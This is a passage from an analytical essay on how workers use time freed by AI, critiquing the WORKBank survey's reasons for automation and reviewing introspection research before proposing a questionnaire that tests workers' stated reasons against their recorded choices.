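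Managers could also decide the order. This should save time when tasks are similar and the worker has little information that the manager lacks, as with the radiologists' scans. It could backfire when the worker knows more. KC and colleagues cite a study of supermarket managers who improved results by overriding the company's stock-ordering system, because they had noticed problems that it missed. A manager who ranks an experienced lawyer's cases from a spreadsheet could easily make her work worse.

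Setting aside blocks of time should help when AI saves time in small pieces. The researchers interviewed in ScienceAlert's article recommend reserving time for important work, although this advice is not a result of the urgency experiments. The trial of Microsoft's Copilot is a reason for caution, because frequent users had longer stretches without email but showed no clear increase in finished documents. They may have done other work that the logs did not record, but a worker who starts a free block without a task in mind can also spend it on whatever seems easiest.

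Other evidence from AI users can also be read in more than one way. For example, Anthropic's engineers used Claude to make small fixes, which could be a drift towards easy tasks or a good use of time now that such fixes are quick to make.

A firm could separate these explanations when it gives staff a new AI tool. Before the tool arrives, managers and workers would rate how valuable, difficult and urgent each waiting task is, so that the ratings could not depend on which tasks people later chose. The firm would then give all the workers the tool and randomly divide them into three groups. The first would get no further help, the second would get a two-hour block each week without messages or meetings, and the third would get the same block with a task chosen in advance. If the first group spent as much time on the highly rated tasks as the other two, the workers would not have needed help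 with choosing. If only the third group spent more time on those tasks, the block alone would not have been enough.

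## The reasons workers give for wanting tasks automated

The most quoted figure on what workers do with freed time comes from asking them why they would want AI to do a task, not from an experiment that would show how they use the time. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks to build a database called WORKBank. Workers picked freeing up time for high-value work as a reason in 69.38% of the answers that favoured automation.

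Others have since treated that percentage as evidence of a cause. *Workers seek AI automation for low value repetitive tasks study finds*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, says freed time drives workers' positive answers. Whether the percentage can support that claim depends on what the workers saw on their screens.

### From the interview to the list of reasons

Shao and colleagues ran the survey from January to May 2025. It covered tasks from the O*NET database that people do on a computer more than once a month.

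Each worker first answered five questions in a spoken interview. They described their job, usual tasks and software, explained how they did the three tasks that took most of their time, and finally said how they envisioned using AI in their daily work.

She then rated tasks from her own occupation, about four on average, skipping any she had never done. For each task, she gave her level of expertise, the share of her time it took and how close it was to her core skills. Next she rated how worried she would be about losing her job if an AI could do the task completely, and how much she enjoyed the task, leaving salary aside. After that, she rated how much she wanted an AI to do it for her, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

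A rating of 3 ("moderately") or more brought up a question about why. She could tick any number of six ready-made reasons:

- Automation would free up her time for "higher-value work".
- The task is repetitive or tedious.
- Automation would make her work better.
- The task is stressful or drains her mentally.
- The task is complicated or difficult.
- Automation would let her handle more output.

All six reasons are in favour of automation, and the published list has no "other" option. Workers who rated a task 1 or 2 did not see the question.

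### What the 69% is a share of

The percentage is a share of ratings, not of workers, so someone who favoured automating four tasks counts four times and someone who favoured none isn't counted. It also includes ratings from people who were only moderately keen. If 60 of every 100 ratings were a 3 or higher, for example, workers would have given the higher-value reason in about 42 of the 100.

Shao and colleagues call freed time the "primary motivation" for automation, but they did not ask workers to rank their reasons. Workers ticked tedium and better quality in 46.6% of cases each, and stress in 25.5%. With the 69% for freed time, these add up to 188%, so workers ticked an average of at least 1.88 reasons per case. A clerk who hates typing in data might tick both tedium and higher-value work. Her two ticks would count equally, even if she would gladly do any other work instead of typing.

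A question about which reason was the main one would have helped. WFH Research's *August 2023 SWAA Questionnaire* (2023), from an American survey on working arrangements, asks some people without a job why they aren't looking for one and includes "Yes, the main reason" among the possible answers.

The higher-value reason also comes first in the published list. People reading down a screen tend to favour options near the top, and Shao and colleagues do not report whether they shuffled the order. WFH Research, by contrast, recorded the order in which each person saw the options in a question about remote jobs. It also randomly chose between a shorter and a more detailed set of questions about reasons, which lets researchers measure how much the wording matters. The order alone probably does not explain the gap of 23 percentage points between the higher-value reason and tedium, but shuffling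 the list might well have narrowed it.

### What the six reasons leave out

The first reason combines two claims, that automation would save the worker time and that she would spend it on more valuable work. Suppose the office worker who writes six reports a week wants an AI to write them so that she can leave at three on Friday. None of the listed reasons matches hers, but she may tick the first because it is the only one that mentions her time.

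The list also covers only two of the five destinations for freed time. It includes more of the same task, in the reason about output, and other tasks if they are worth more. Workers could not choose a slower pace, or other tasks that are worth no more, such as catching up on invoices instead of writing reports. These omissions may have mattered less than one would think, since 85% of the Danish workers who saved time expected to spend it on other tasks even though they could choose breaks or leisure.

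Shao and colleagues did not define "higher-value", so a worker could have meant work that earns the firm more, pays her more or is more fulfilling. The researchers recruited 184 of their original 1,678 participants through Upwork, a freelancing website. A freelancer who finishes early can take on a better-paying client, but a payroll clerk on a fixed salary must have meant something else. We can't compare the Upwork recruits' answers with everyone else's because the researchers, to protect privacy, did not link ratings to where they had recruited each person.

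The answer also doesn't show that the automated task had little value, although Shao and colleagues conclude that workers want automation for "low-value and repetitive tasks". A lawyer might want an AI to draft contracts so that she can spend the day in court, even if drafting contracts is the second most valuable thing she does.

Workers were not asked what work would fill the time they saved, or for how many hours. Their answers about the share of time each task takes give a rough upper limit on the time saved. The options were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%, so a worker who picked 10% and works 40 hours a week could save at most four hours, minus any time spent checking the AI's work. These options are too coarse for a task that takes half an hour.

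Workers also had to imagine an AI that could do the task completely "for you", with no mention of pay, targets or staffing. They may have assumed that the saved time would be theirs. At Cabot Bank, most of the time saved by upstairs clerks went to the employer, which cut 180 positions. AI agents can now do many of these tasks from start to finish, so researchers could ask the same workers about hours they have actually saved.

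### What workers said before they saw the list

On the Stanford SALT Lab's project website, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, the researchers write that they collected workers' motives with both checkboxes and free-form questions. The shares they published come only from the checkboxes. The printed questionnaire has no free-form question about why a worker wants a particular task automated, so the free-form answers probably come from the spoken interviews.

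Shao and colleagues used a language model to sort the interviews into themes, but they looked at workers' fears about AI and how they pictured working with it, rather than why they wanted tasks automated. When asked how they envisioned using AI, 28% of workers voiced some concern or negative feeling, and 45% of those did not trust AI to be accurate or capable enough. About 23% wanted an AI with a specific role, and 16.5% mentioned leaving some of their work to it entirely.

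A third analysis, counting how many workers brought up time for better work, would be more useful here than the checkboxes, because the workers spoke before they had seen any list. The paper prints ten of the interviews at length, and none of those ten workers talks about moving to more valuable work. One art director wants AI to make the workflow "less repetitive and tedious", and an aerospace engineer hopes it will make engine faults easier to find. But ten interviews are very few, and Shao and colleagues picked them to illustrate opposition to AI or jobs that need a lot of human involvement.

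### Why colleagues disagreed about the same task

Workers who do the same task mostly gave different ratings of how much they wanted it automated. Shao and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the variance in the ratings lay between tasks. The ratings for each task should have been more alike if some tasks were simply better candidates for automation.

They got this figure by splitting each rating into three parts. The first is what they could predict from the worker's characteristics, such as age, income and attitudes to AI. The second is shared by everybody who rated the same task, and the third is whatever remains. The shared part had a variance of 0.066 and the remainder a variance of 1.254, which gives

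0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

Differences between tasks account for 5% of the variance in ratings that remains after accounting for the workers' characteristics. On the five-point scale, a task's average rating typically differed from the overall average by about 0.26 points, while individual ratings of the same task typically differed from that task's average by about 1.1. Workers with more than ten years' experience gave ratings 0.23 points higher than those with one or two years, a gap nearly as large as the typical difference between a task and the overall average.

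Averaging over many workers would cancel out much of this disagreement, but each task had only about seven ratings. With so few, chance typically moves a task's average by 0.42 points (1.12/√7), which is more than the real differences between tasks, so the exact ranking means little. Scheduling appointments with clients, a task rated by tax preparers, ranked first with a perfect 5.0, but the survey included only ten tax preparers.

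Shao and colleagues consider the 5% a real signal, and they also looked at 238 tasks for which the signal was stronger. Differences between tasks accounted for 40.5% of the variance in that group. However, they had selected tasks on which workers agreed and whose average was far from the overall mean, which by itself raises the percentage.

The 5% figure describes how much workers wanted automation, not their reasons for wanting it. But if that desire depends mostly on the worker, the reasons may too. A worker who ticks "higher-value work" for scheduling, data analysis and every other task she rates is probably expressing a general belief about automation. Comparing each worker's answers across tasks would show how common this is.

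### The case for making people think first

Shao and colleagues argue that workers give more considered ratings if they first talk about their work and then think about what they might lose. Speaking is quicker than typing, and someone who has just explained how she prepares a budget has a real task in mind. The questions about job loss and enjoyment should also discourage workers from hastily agreeing to automation.

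This is a good argument, and it supports the finding that workers on balance favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks. Their ratings also make sense overall, since workers wanted less automation where they enjoyed the task more (a correlation of −0.28) or worried more about their job (−0.22).

But preparation can also steer people's answers. The questions about worry and enjoyment raised two reasons to say no to automation, while the last interview question was worded as if the worker would use AI. The survey then listed six reasons to say yes. Every worker went through the same sequence, so its effect on the answers is unknown. The researchers could have measured it by leaving out the interview and the two questions for a random half of the workers.

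The survey shows that people in a wide range of computer-based jobs would welcome automation of some of their work, though seldom with great enthusiasm. Only about 7% of tasks had an average rating of 4 or more, and about 6% had an average of 2 or less. Opinions differed a lot between sectors, and workers in arts, design and media favoured automation, on balance, for just 17.1% of tasks. The participants were somewhat younger than the American workforce and most came from online platforms, so they may have been more comfortable with AI than others in their jobs.

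We can also reasonably conclude that time for higher-value work appeals to many people who are open to automation, since tedium was also an option and they ticked it much less often. Their choices are evidence of what attracts them to automation, but reveal little about how they would spend the time.

### An earlier survey that let workers expect losses

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a January 2024 survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. The survey asked about the effects of robots as well as AI, and workers could answer that automation would make their jobs worse. Amazon, which uses many robots, sponsored the survey, but the researchers designed it and say they worked independently.

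The table shows the share of workers who expected a positive effect minus the share who expected a negative one, for four of the countries.

| Country | Safety and comfort | Control over one's work | Learning and career growth | Pay | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +30 | +14 | +35 | −1 | −5 |
| United Kingdom | +29 | +19 | +34 | +3 | +1 |
| Germany | +33 | +20 | +35 | +10 | +11 |
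| Italy | +46 | +40 | +36 | +18 | +14 |

Many more Americans expected automation to help their careers than to harm them, but they were evenly split on whether it would help or harm their pay. A worker could therefore truthfully tick "higher-value work" without expecting a raise, and that answer alone would not show whether they expected one.

In an experiment, Armstrong and colleagues also described an invented technology called Alpha to workers. They told a random group that they would get a bonus if Alpha made them more productive, another that they could give input on how to use it, and the rest only that their employer would provide it. The promise of a bonus made workers more positive about Alpha, while the chance to give input had no significant effect. So people's opinions of a hypothetical technology depend partly on who they think will gain from it, which the WORKBank question didn't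 specify.

In Armstrong and colleagues' survey, workers whose jobs involved solving complex problems were more positive about automation. Complex problem-solving predicted workers' attitudes better than the amount of routine work they did. These workers may have something more interesting to do with the saved time, or they may feel harder to replace. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not ask what people would do with the time.

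### When a language model fills the hours

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide what to do with the hours AI saves, and requires a reason for each decision. From UK Civil Service job adverts, the researchers picked 10,000 roles that mixed tasks AI could largely do with tasks it couldn't.

The model first removed every task it classified as one AI could handle, then replaced it with a new one. It changed at least one task in 96% of the roles, but replaced only 12% of all tasks. About two-thirds of the replacements explicitly involved checking AI output.

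The researchers then estimated how much time each change freed. They had no records of how civil servants spend their time, so they assumed that the tasks in an advert fill a 37-hour week and that each takes three-quarters as long as the one listed before it. In an advert with eight tasks, the third would take 5.8 hours and the fifth 3.3. If the model replaced the third task with one it ranked fifth by time, the change freed 2.5 hours. By this method, about half of the changed roles gained time, on average 2.7 hours a week.

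Finally, the model generated new tasks for those hours. Before each task, it had to write a sentence explaining why the task was a good use of the time and suited the role's seniority. Its instructions called for valuable work and ruled out filler.

Even so, the model mostly proposed routine reporting and monitoring, such as keeping trackers, writing regular summaries and checking samples of cases. A second model scored every task from 0 to 1 by how much of it current AI could do. The new tasks averaged 0.55, compared with 0.41 for the tasks the role had kept, so the freed hours went to work that was, on average, easier to automate than the rest of the job.

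When the researchers also told the model to propose only work that AI could not already do well, the share of new tasks involving direct contact with people, such as coaching and meetings, rose from about 23% to 44%.

The model wrote each reason before choosing a task, whereas workers ticked theirs after giving a rating. A language model writes its text piece by piece, so the reason could have influenced the choice. That may make the model's reasons seem more trustworthy, but the instructions required a favourable reason for every task, much as the WORKBank list offered only favourable ones. The model could leave the gained hours empty, and did so in 15% of the roles that had gained time, but it could not propose a shorter day.

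The model also had no inbox, manager or wish to go home, all of which shape a worker's choice. The proposals depended on which model the researchers used. In a pilot with the same 100 roles and identical instructions, one model replaced 76 tasks and another replaced 137.

Ledingham and colleagues say these are proposals, which neither managers nor staff have checked. They are best read as plausible job designs that a department could consider. To test whether they also predict behaviour, the researchers could give civil servants in some of these roles an AI tool and have them keep diaries of how they spend their time. If the saved hours also went to trackers and summaries, the model would have correctly predicted some of what people do.

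## Whether people can report their reasons accurately

A civil servant who kept such a diary could say whether she spent Thursday afternoon updating a tracker. If asked why she did that instead of going home, she would probably have an answer, but psychologists have argued for half a century about where such answers come from.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people mostly cannot observe the thinking behind their choices, and that when asked for a reason, they look for a plausible cause and report that. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

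### Four identical pairs of stockings

Their best-known evidence came from a pretend consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and then why they had chosen it. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before they decide.

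Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried glance at the interviewer. A similar survey of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right-hand side.

People can also name an influence that had no effect. In another experiment, students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor rated it no lower than students who watched without the noise, yet 55% of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Disliking a film because of noise sounds reasonable, unlike preferring a pair of stockings because of its position.

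On this account, outsiders should be able to guess people's reasons about as well as those people can report them. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows asked students to judge a job applicant from a long file. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The students then said how much each fact had influenced them, while others, who had not read the file, guessed how much each fact would influence a person's judgment.

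The two groups gave very similar answers. For the applicant's intelligence, the students' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects of the five facts, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. The correlations for the students' reports were −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed.

If the same is true of automation, people who have never used AI should be able to predict what its users say about the time it saves them. Anyone could come up with the answer "It frees me for higher-value work."

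### Objections to the method

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that the theory was hard to disprove and that some of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that people did have some access to their own reasons. They thought researchers should ask when people have this access, rather than whether they have it.

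The low correlations in that experiment are weak evidence because each one compares average reports with average effects across only five facts. With five points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The close match between students and outsiders is stronger evidence because it appeared in all four judgments.

The people in the stocking survey may also have known more than they admitted. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the 1977 results do not hold up once one considers what participants thought the researchers wanted to hear. Someone who suspects that she picked the last pair because it was last may not want to tell a stranger. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge this possibility, and also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

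The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that the stocking survey tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, not whether they could observe themselves making it. A shopper might truthfully report that she compared the pairs one by one and that the last felt softest, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. By the same argument, workers can honestly describe how they decided to use their freed time, but their accounts are of limited use to an employer who wants to change how they spend it, because the employer needs to know the causes.

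Wilson later retreated somewhat. According to Wikipedia's *Introspection illusion*, he conceded in 2002 that the claims of 1977 had gone too far.

### What people can remember thinking

In the model that Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data*, people can report what they were paying attention to, either during a task or soon afterwards. When asked about something they never paid attention to, they have nothing to remember and must work out an answer.

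People answer accurately when asked about something they had in mind. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants said where each card would go and put it there on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The shoppers, by contrast, had presumably never thought about the order of the stockings, so they could not recall its influence.

The theory also explains why some questions about freed time are hard to answer. A worker cannot remember why she writes more reports than a colleague without AI, because she never made that comparison. She also cannot remember a decision she has not yet made. Ericsson and Simon write that questions about imaginary situations "can never tap subjects' memories for their cognitive processes". WORKBank's question about why workers would want a task automated is one of these, so the answers may be good predictions, but they are not reports of a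 choice.

Details make an answer more believable. Ericsson and Simon point out that someone who says she broke a problem into smaller goals could easily be guessing, but she would find it hard to name the particular goals without remembering them. Likewise, a worker who says she used her free hour for "more strategic work" has told us less than one who says she rang a client about a contract that was about to lapse.

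### Defending a choice one did not make

Even detailed reasons can be wrong, though. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes experiments in which people looked at photographs of two women and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

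In the original experiment, published in 2005, people noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In a later one, 80 people chose between two faces in each of 15 pairs, with four seconds per choice, and noticed 27.5% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made. One person said that the woman they had rejected had big eyes and "a nice mouth, very shapely I think".

Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for real choices and those they gave for swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues then used word counts and a computer analysis of meaning to compare 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped choices, and found very few differences.

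People may still have explained their real choices accurately. Someone who picked a face for its eyes would say so, but someone looking at the wrong photograph could also praise the eyes. The experiments show that a fluent, specific explanation can be wrong. However, they involved quick choices between strangers' faces, with nothing at stake. A worker would surely notice if someone told her that she had spent the afternoon with a client when she had been doing invoices. She might not notice a smaller error, such as a survey that describes her hour of email as "client communication". Researchers should therefore let workers say what they did before asking them to explain it.

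### A hundred choices between homes

The strongest evidence that people can report their reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 Americans. Of these, 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

Each person in the first group made 100 choices between two options. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary rental homes, and a table listed nine attributes of each, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In the third, the options were real films, and people had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

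The researchers could check these ratings because the choices themselves reveal what people cared about. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight and chooses the option with the higher total:

value of an option = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is how well the option does on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and w is the attribute's weight. Suppose a woman choosing a home cares only about size and kitchen, with weights of 0.75 and 0.20. A large home with a poor kitchen (0.9 and 0.1) scores about 0.70, and a medium-sized home with a good kitchen (0.5 and 0.9) scores about 0.56, so she takes the large one. If the weights were swapped, she would take the medium-sized one. A computer can find the weights that best fit 100 of her choices. Morris and colleagues also fitted simpler methods, such as deciding on one attribute alone, because many people use shortcuts.

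They then calculated the correlation between the nine weights each person reported and the nine that fitted that person's choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Before learning the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes.

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate when describing their overall method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% described it entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

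Morris and colleagues then made the comparison that had been evidence against people's accuracy in 1977. Each member of the second group saw all the choices one person had made and earned more for estimating that person's weights more accurately. The people who had made the choices got no such bonus but still estimated their own weights more accurately than the second group did.

| Choices | Average correlation for the person who chose | Average correlation for the outside observer |
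|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | About 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | About 0.32 |

The people who chose must have known something that their choices alone did not show. They may have remembered what they were thinking, or already known, for example, that they hate small homes. The researchers do not rule out the second explanation but consider it less likely, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

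This result is compatible with the stocking survey. Morris and colleagues asked only about attributes that people could see in the table, and they shuffled the order of the options, so they did not test whether people could detect the influence of an option's position. A worker may know that she cares about deadlines and important clients, yet not realise that she tends to answer whichever email is at the top of her inbox.

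### Which of these conditions hold for freed time

The table compares the conditions in Morris and colleagues' experiment with two questions that a survey could ask.

| Condition in the experiment | "Why did you turn to the invoices at three yesterday?" | "Why would you want AI to do this task?" |
|---|---|---|
| The person has made the choice | Yes | No |
| It happened minutes ago | No, but it was only yesterday | There is no choice to remember |
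| She has made many similar choices | Yes, she often decides what to do next | Probably not |
| She saw all the options and their features | Partly, if she keeps a list of waiting tasks | No |
| She knew that she should notice how she chose | Only if the researchers told her beforehand | No |
| She has little reason to hide the answer | Yes, unless she was avoiding something | Not if she wants an easier day |

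The question about yesterday has most of the advantages, while the question about the future has almost none. Even the question about yesterday is harder than the one in the experiment. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to notice when nobody sets them out in a table.

People can still predict their own behaviour quite well in familiar, everyday situations, according to evidence cited in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025). A worker who has used an AI tool for months can probably say what she will do if it saves her an hour. A worker who has to imagine an AI that does her whole task faces a much less familiar situation.

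People who report their reasons accurately may still be bad at estimating time. METR's developers misjudged whether AI had made them faster, but they might have known exactly why they chose to use it. In Morris and colleagues' studies, the accuracy of people's introspection ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and their descriptions of how well they introspect did not predict it, so researchers can't identify accurate reporters by asking people how self-aware they are.

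### When asking "why" changes the answer

So far the choice came first and the question afterwards. If people think about their reasons before they choose, they may choose differently.

In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than those who only gave ratings. In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses, and analysing their reasons again made their choices less like those experts recommended. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, this is probably because people who look for reasons focus on features that stand out but hardly matter. For example, a jam's lumpiness may be easier to describe than the reason it tastes good.

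Forty-nine people are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and a student who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that thinking about reasons might in some respects make people's opinions better informed, but they argue that it can also leave people less satisfied with what they choose.

At work, asking people for their reasons could steer them away from valuable tasks or toward them. Suppose the office worker has a free hour and is about to train a new colleague, which she enjoys and which will save the firm time later. If a survey makes her justify this first, she may switch to the invoices because they are easier to defend. But the question could also remind her of a valuable project she still has to do, much as reminders of the payoffs made people less drawn to urgent tasks in the experiments with chocolates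 and gift cards.

Researchers therefore face a trade-off over when to ask people for their reasons. Haaland and colleagues suggest asking on the same screen as the decision, perhaps before people decide, so that they have less chance to make up a justification. They warn that this may make people deliberate longer and so change the decision. Asking later doesn't affect the decision but gives people more time to forget their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passed.

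### Answers that sound good

A worker may know her real reason but give a different one. She might say "I caught up on other work" instead of "I needed a rest" because it sounds better, especially if she thinks her manager might see the answer. Haaland and colleagues note that people are more likely to invent reasons afterwards when some reasons make them look better than others.

Anonymity helps only if people believe in it. Another way to protect them is a list experiment, in which nobody has to admit to anything in particular. A random half of the workers see four harmless statements, such as "I had a meeting yesterday", and say only how many are true. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I used some of my working time to take it easy". The share who took it easy is then

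average count with five statements − average count with four statements

If workers whose list includes taking it easy count an average of 2.4 items that apply to them, and the other half count 2.0, then about 40% of workers took it easy, though nobody knows which ones. The method needs many people, because even with 500 in each half and counts that typically vary by about one, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 27% to 53%. It also can't measure how long anyone rested. But if only 10% of workers admitted to taking it easy when asked directly, the list experiment would show that many were hiding it.

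### Letting people use their own words

*Methods for the Classification of Data from Open-Ended Questions in Surveys* (Landesvatter, 2024) traces follow-up "why" questions to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld in 1935. These questions became less popular as surveys moved to fixed lists of answers, which are quicker to complete and much easier to count.

Haaland and colleagues argue for bringing back open questions. A list of possible reasons can suggest one that people had not thought of or omit the one they had. In an open text box, a worker can write that she did the invoices because the office was noisy and she couldn't concentrate on anything else, a reason few researchers would think to list. Her answer may also show that she misunderstood the question.

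Open questions take more effort to answer than closed ones, so more people skip them or answer too vaguely to be useful. Those who answer may differ from those who don't. Researchers then have to sort the answers into categories, and using a language model for this can introduce its own biases, so Haaland and colleagues advise checking its work against human coders. Respondents can also have an AI write their answers, which is an obvious risk in a survey of people who use AI at work, and blocking pasted text stops only some of them.

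The reasons may still be false, because a worker who doesn't know why she chose the invoices will be just as wrong when she answers in her own words. Haaland and colleagues argue that even a rationalisation is informative, because it shows how people understand their own behaviour. For example, an employer could learn what staff consider a respectable use of saved time.

A short follow-up question can make a vague answer more useful. Landesvatter describes questions that ask people why they picked a particular answer from a list. After someone ticks "higher-value work", the survey could ask which piece of work they had in mind.

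### A questionnaire for freed time

Suppose a firm gives an AI tool to a random half of its 1,200 office workers. Over the next three months, all 1,200 fill in the same questionnaire on ten randomly chosen mornings.

1. When did you start and stop work yesterday? Include anything you did in the evening.
2. Think of the first time after [a random time] that you changed from one activity to another. What did you change from, and what did you change to?
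3. What were you mainly doing in each half-hour of the day, and was the pace easy, normal or hard? The list of activities includes breaks, chatting, and waiting for an AI to finish.
4. For which of these activities did you use AI?
5. At the change you described in question 2, what else could you have done? Include taking a break or finishing for the day.
6. Why did you choose what you did? Please answer in your own words.
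7. Which of these reasons played a part, and which mattered most? The list, in random order, is: it was due soon; somebody asked me to; it was quick; I enjoy it; it was worth more to my employer; I wanted an easier spell; I had nothing else to do; another reason; no particular reason.
8. If it was worth more to your employer, what was the work, and what made it worth more?

The firm also divides the workers at random into three groups of 400, each with equal numbers of people with and without the tool. The first group never sees questions 6 to 8. The second answers them at the end, after reporting their hours. The third answers question 6 right after question 2, before reporting any hours, and answers questions 7 and 8 at the end. Workers stay in the same group for all ten mornings.

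The difference in hours between workers with and without the tool shows where the saved time went, and the reasons help to explain it.

| Step | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about yesterday in half-hours | Guesses about a typical week | People forget short breaks and quick requests to an AI |
| List rest and an easy pace alongside other activities | People who rested have no suitable answer | Some will still hide it |
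| Let a random time pick the choice to explain | People choose an example that flatters them | That choice may be unusual for them |
| Ask for reasons in their own words before showing a list | The list suggests reasons | Vague, missing or AI-written answers |
| Shuffle the list and allow "no particular reason" | A favoured first option and pressure to invent a reason | People may still pick whatever sounds sensible |
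| Vary whether and when "why" appears | An unnoticed effect of the question on reported hours or later work | Which of the stated reasons are true |
| Compare reported hours with work records | Errors about time spent on the computer | Records miss conversations and cannot reveal motives |

Comparing reports with work records helps separate a change in what people report from a change in what they do. Suppose workers who never see a "why" question report 40 minutes of rest a day, and those who see it early report 28. If the software logs show the same idle time for both groups, the question has probably made people less willing to admit to resting. If the second group also has less idle time, having to justify their choices may have led them to rest less. With 400 people in each group, and daily rest typically varying by 40 minutes from person to person, chance would rarely produce a gap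 of more than about six minutes.

Workers will know about the logs, and some may rest less or keep a document open while they chat. This affects all the groups, so comparisons between them should still be fair, but the measured total of rest will probably be too low.

The firm can also test the reasons themselves by showing a colleague what a worker did and what else she could have done, and paying the colleague for guessing the worker's main reason. If colleagues' guesses predict the worker's later choices as well as her own answers do, her answers add little to what her colleagues could have said.

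The other test is based on the study of homes and films. Managers could rate each waiting task for value, urgency, length and difficulty, and the firm could then record 100 occasions on which some of the workers chose a task from the list. From these choices, it could estimate how much weight each worker gave to each factor, and compare those weights with the reasons the worker gave. If a worker usually says that value mattered most, but her choices follow the deadlines, her explanation is probably wrong. But she might disagree with her manager about which tasks are valuable, so the firm should ask her to rate them too, before she chooses.
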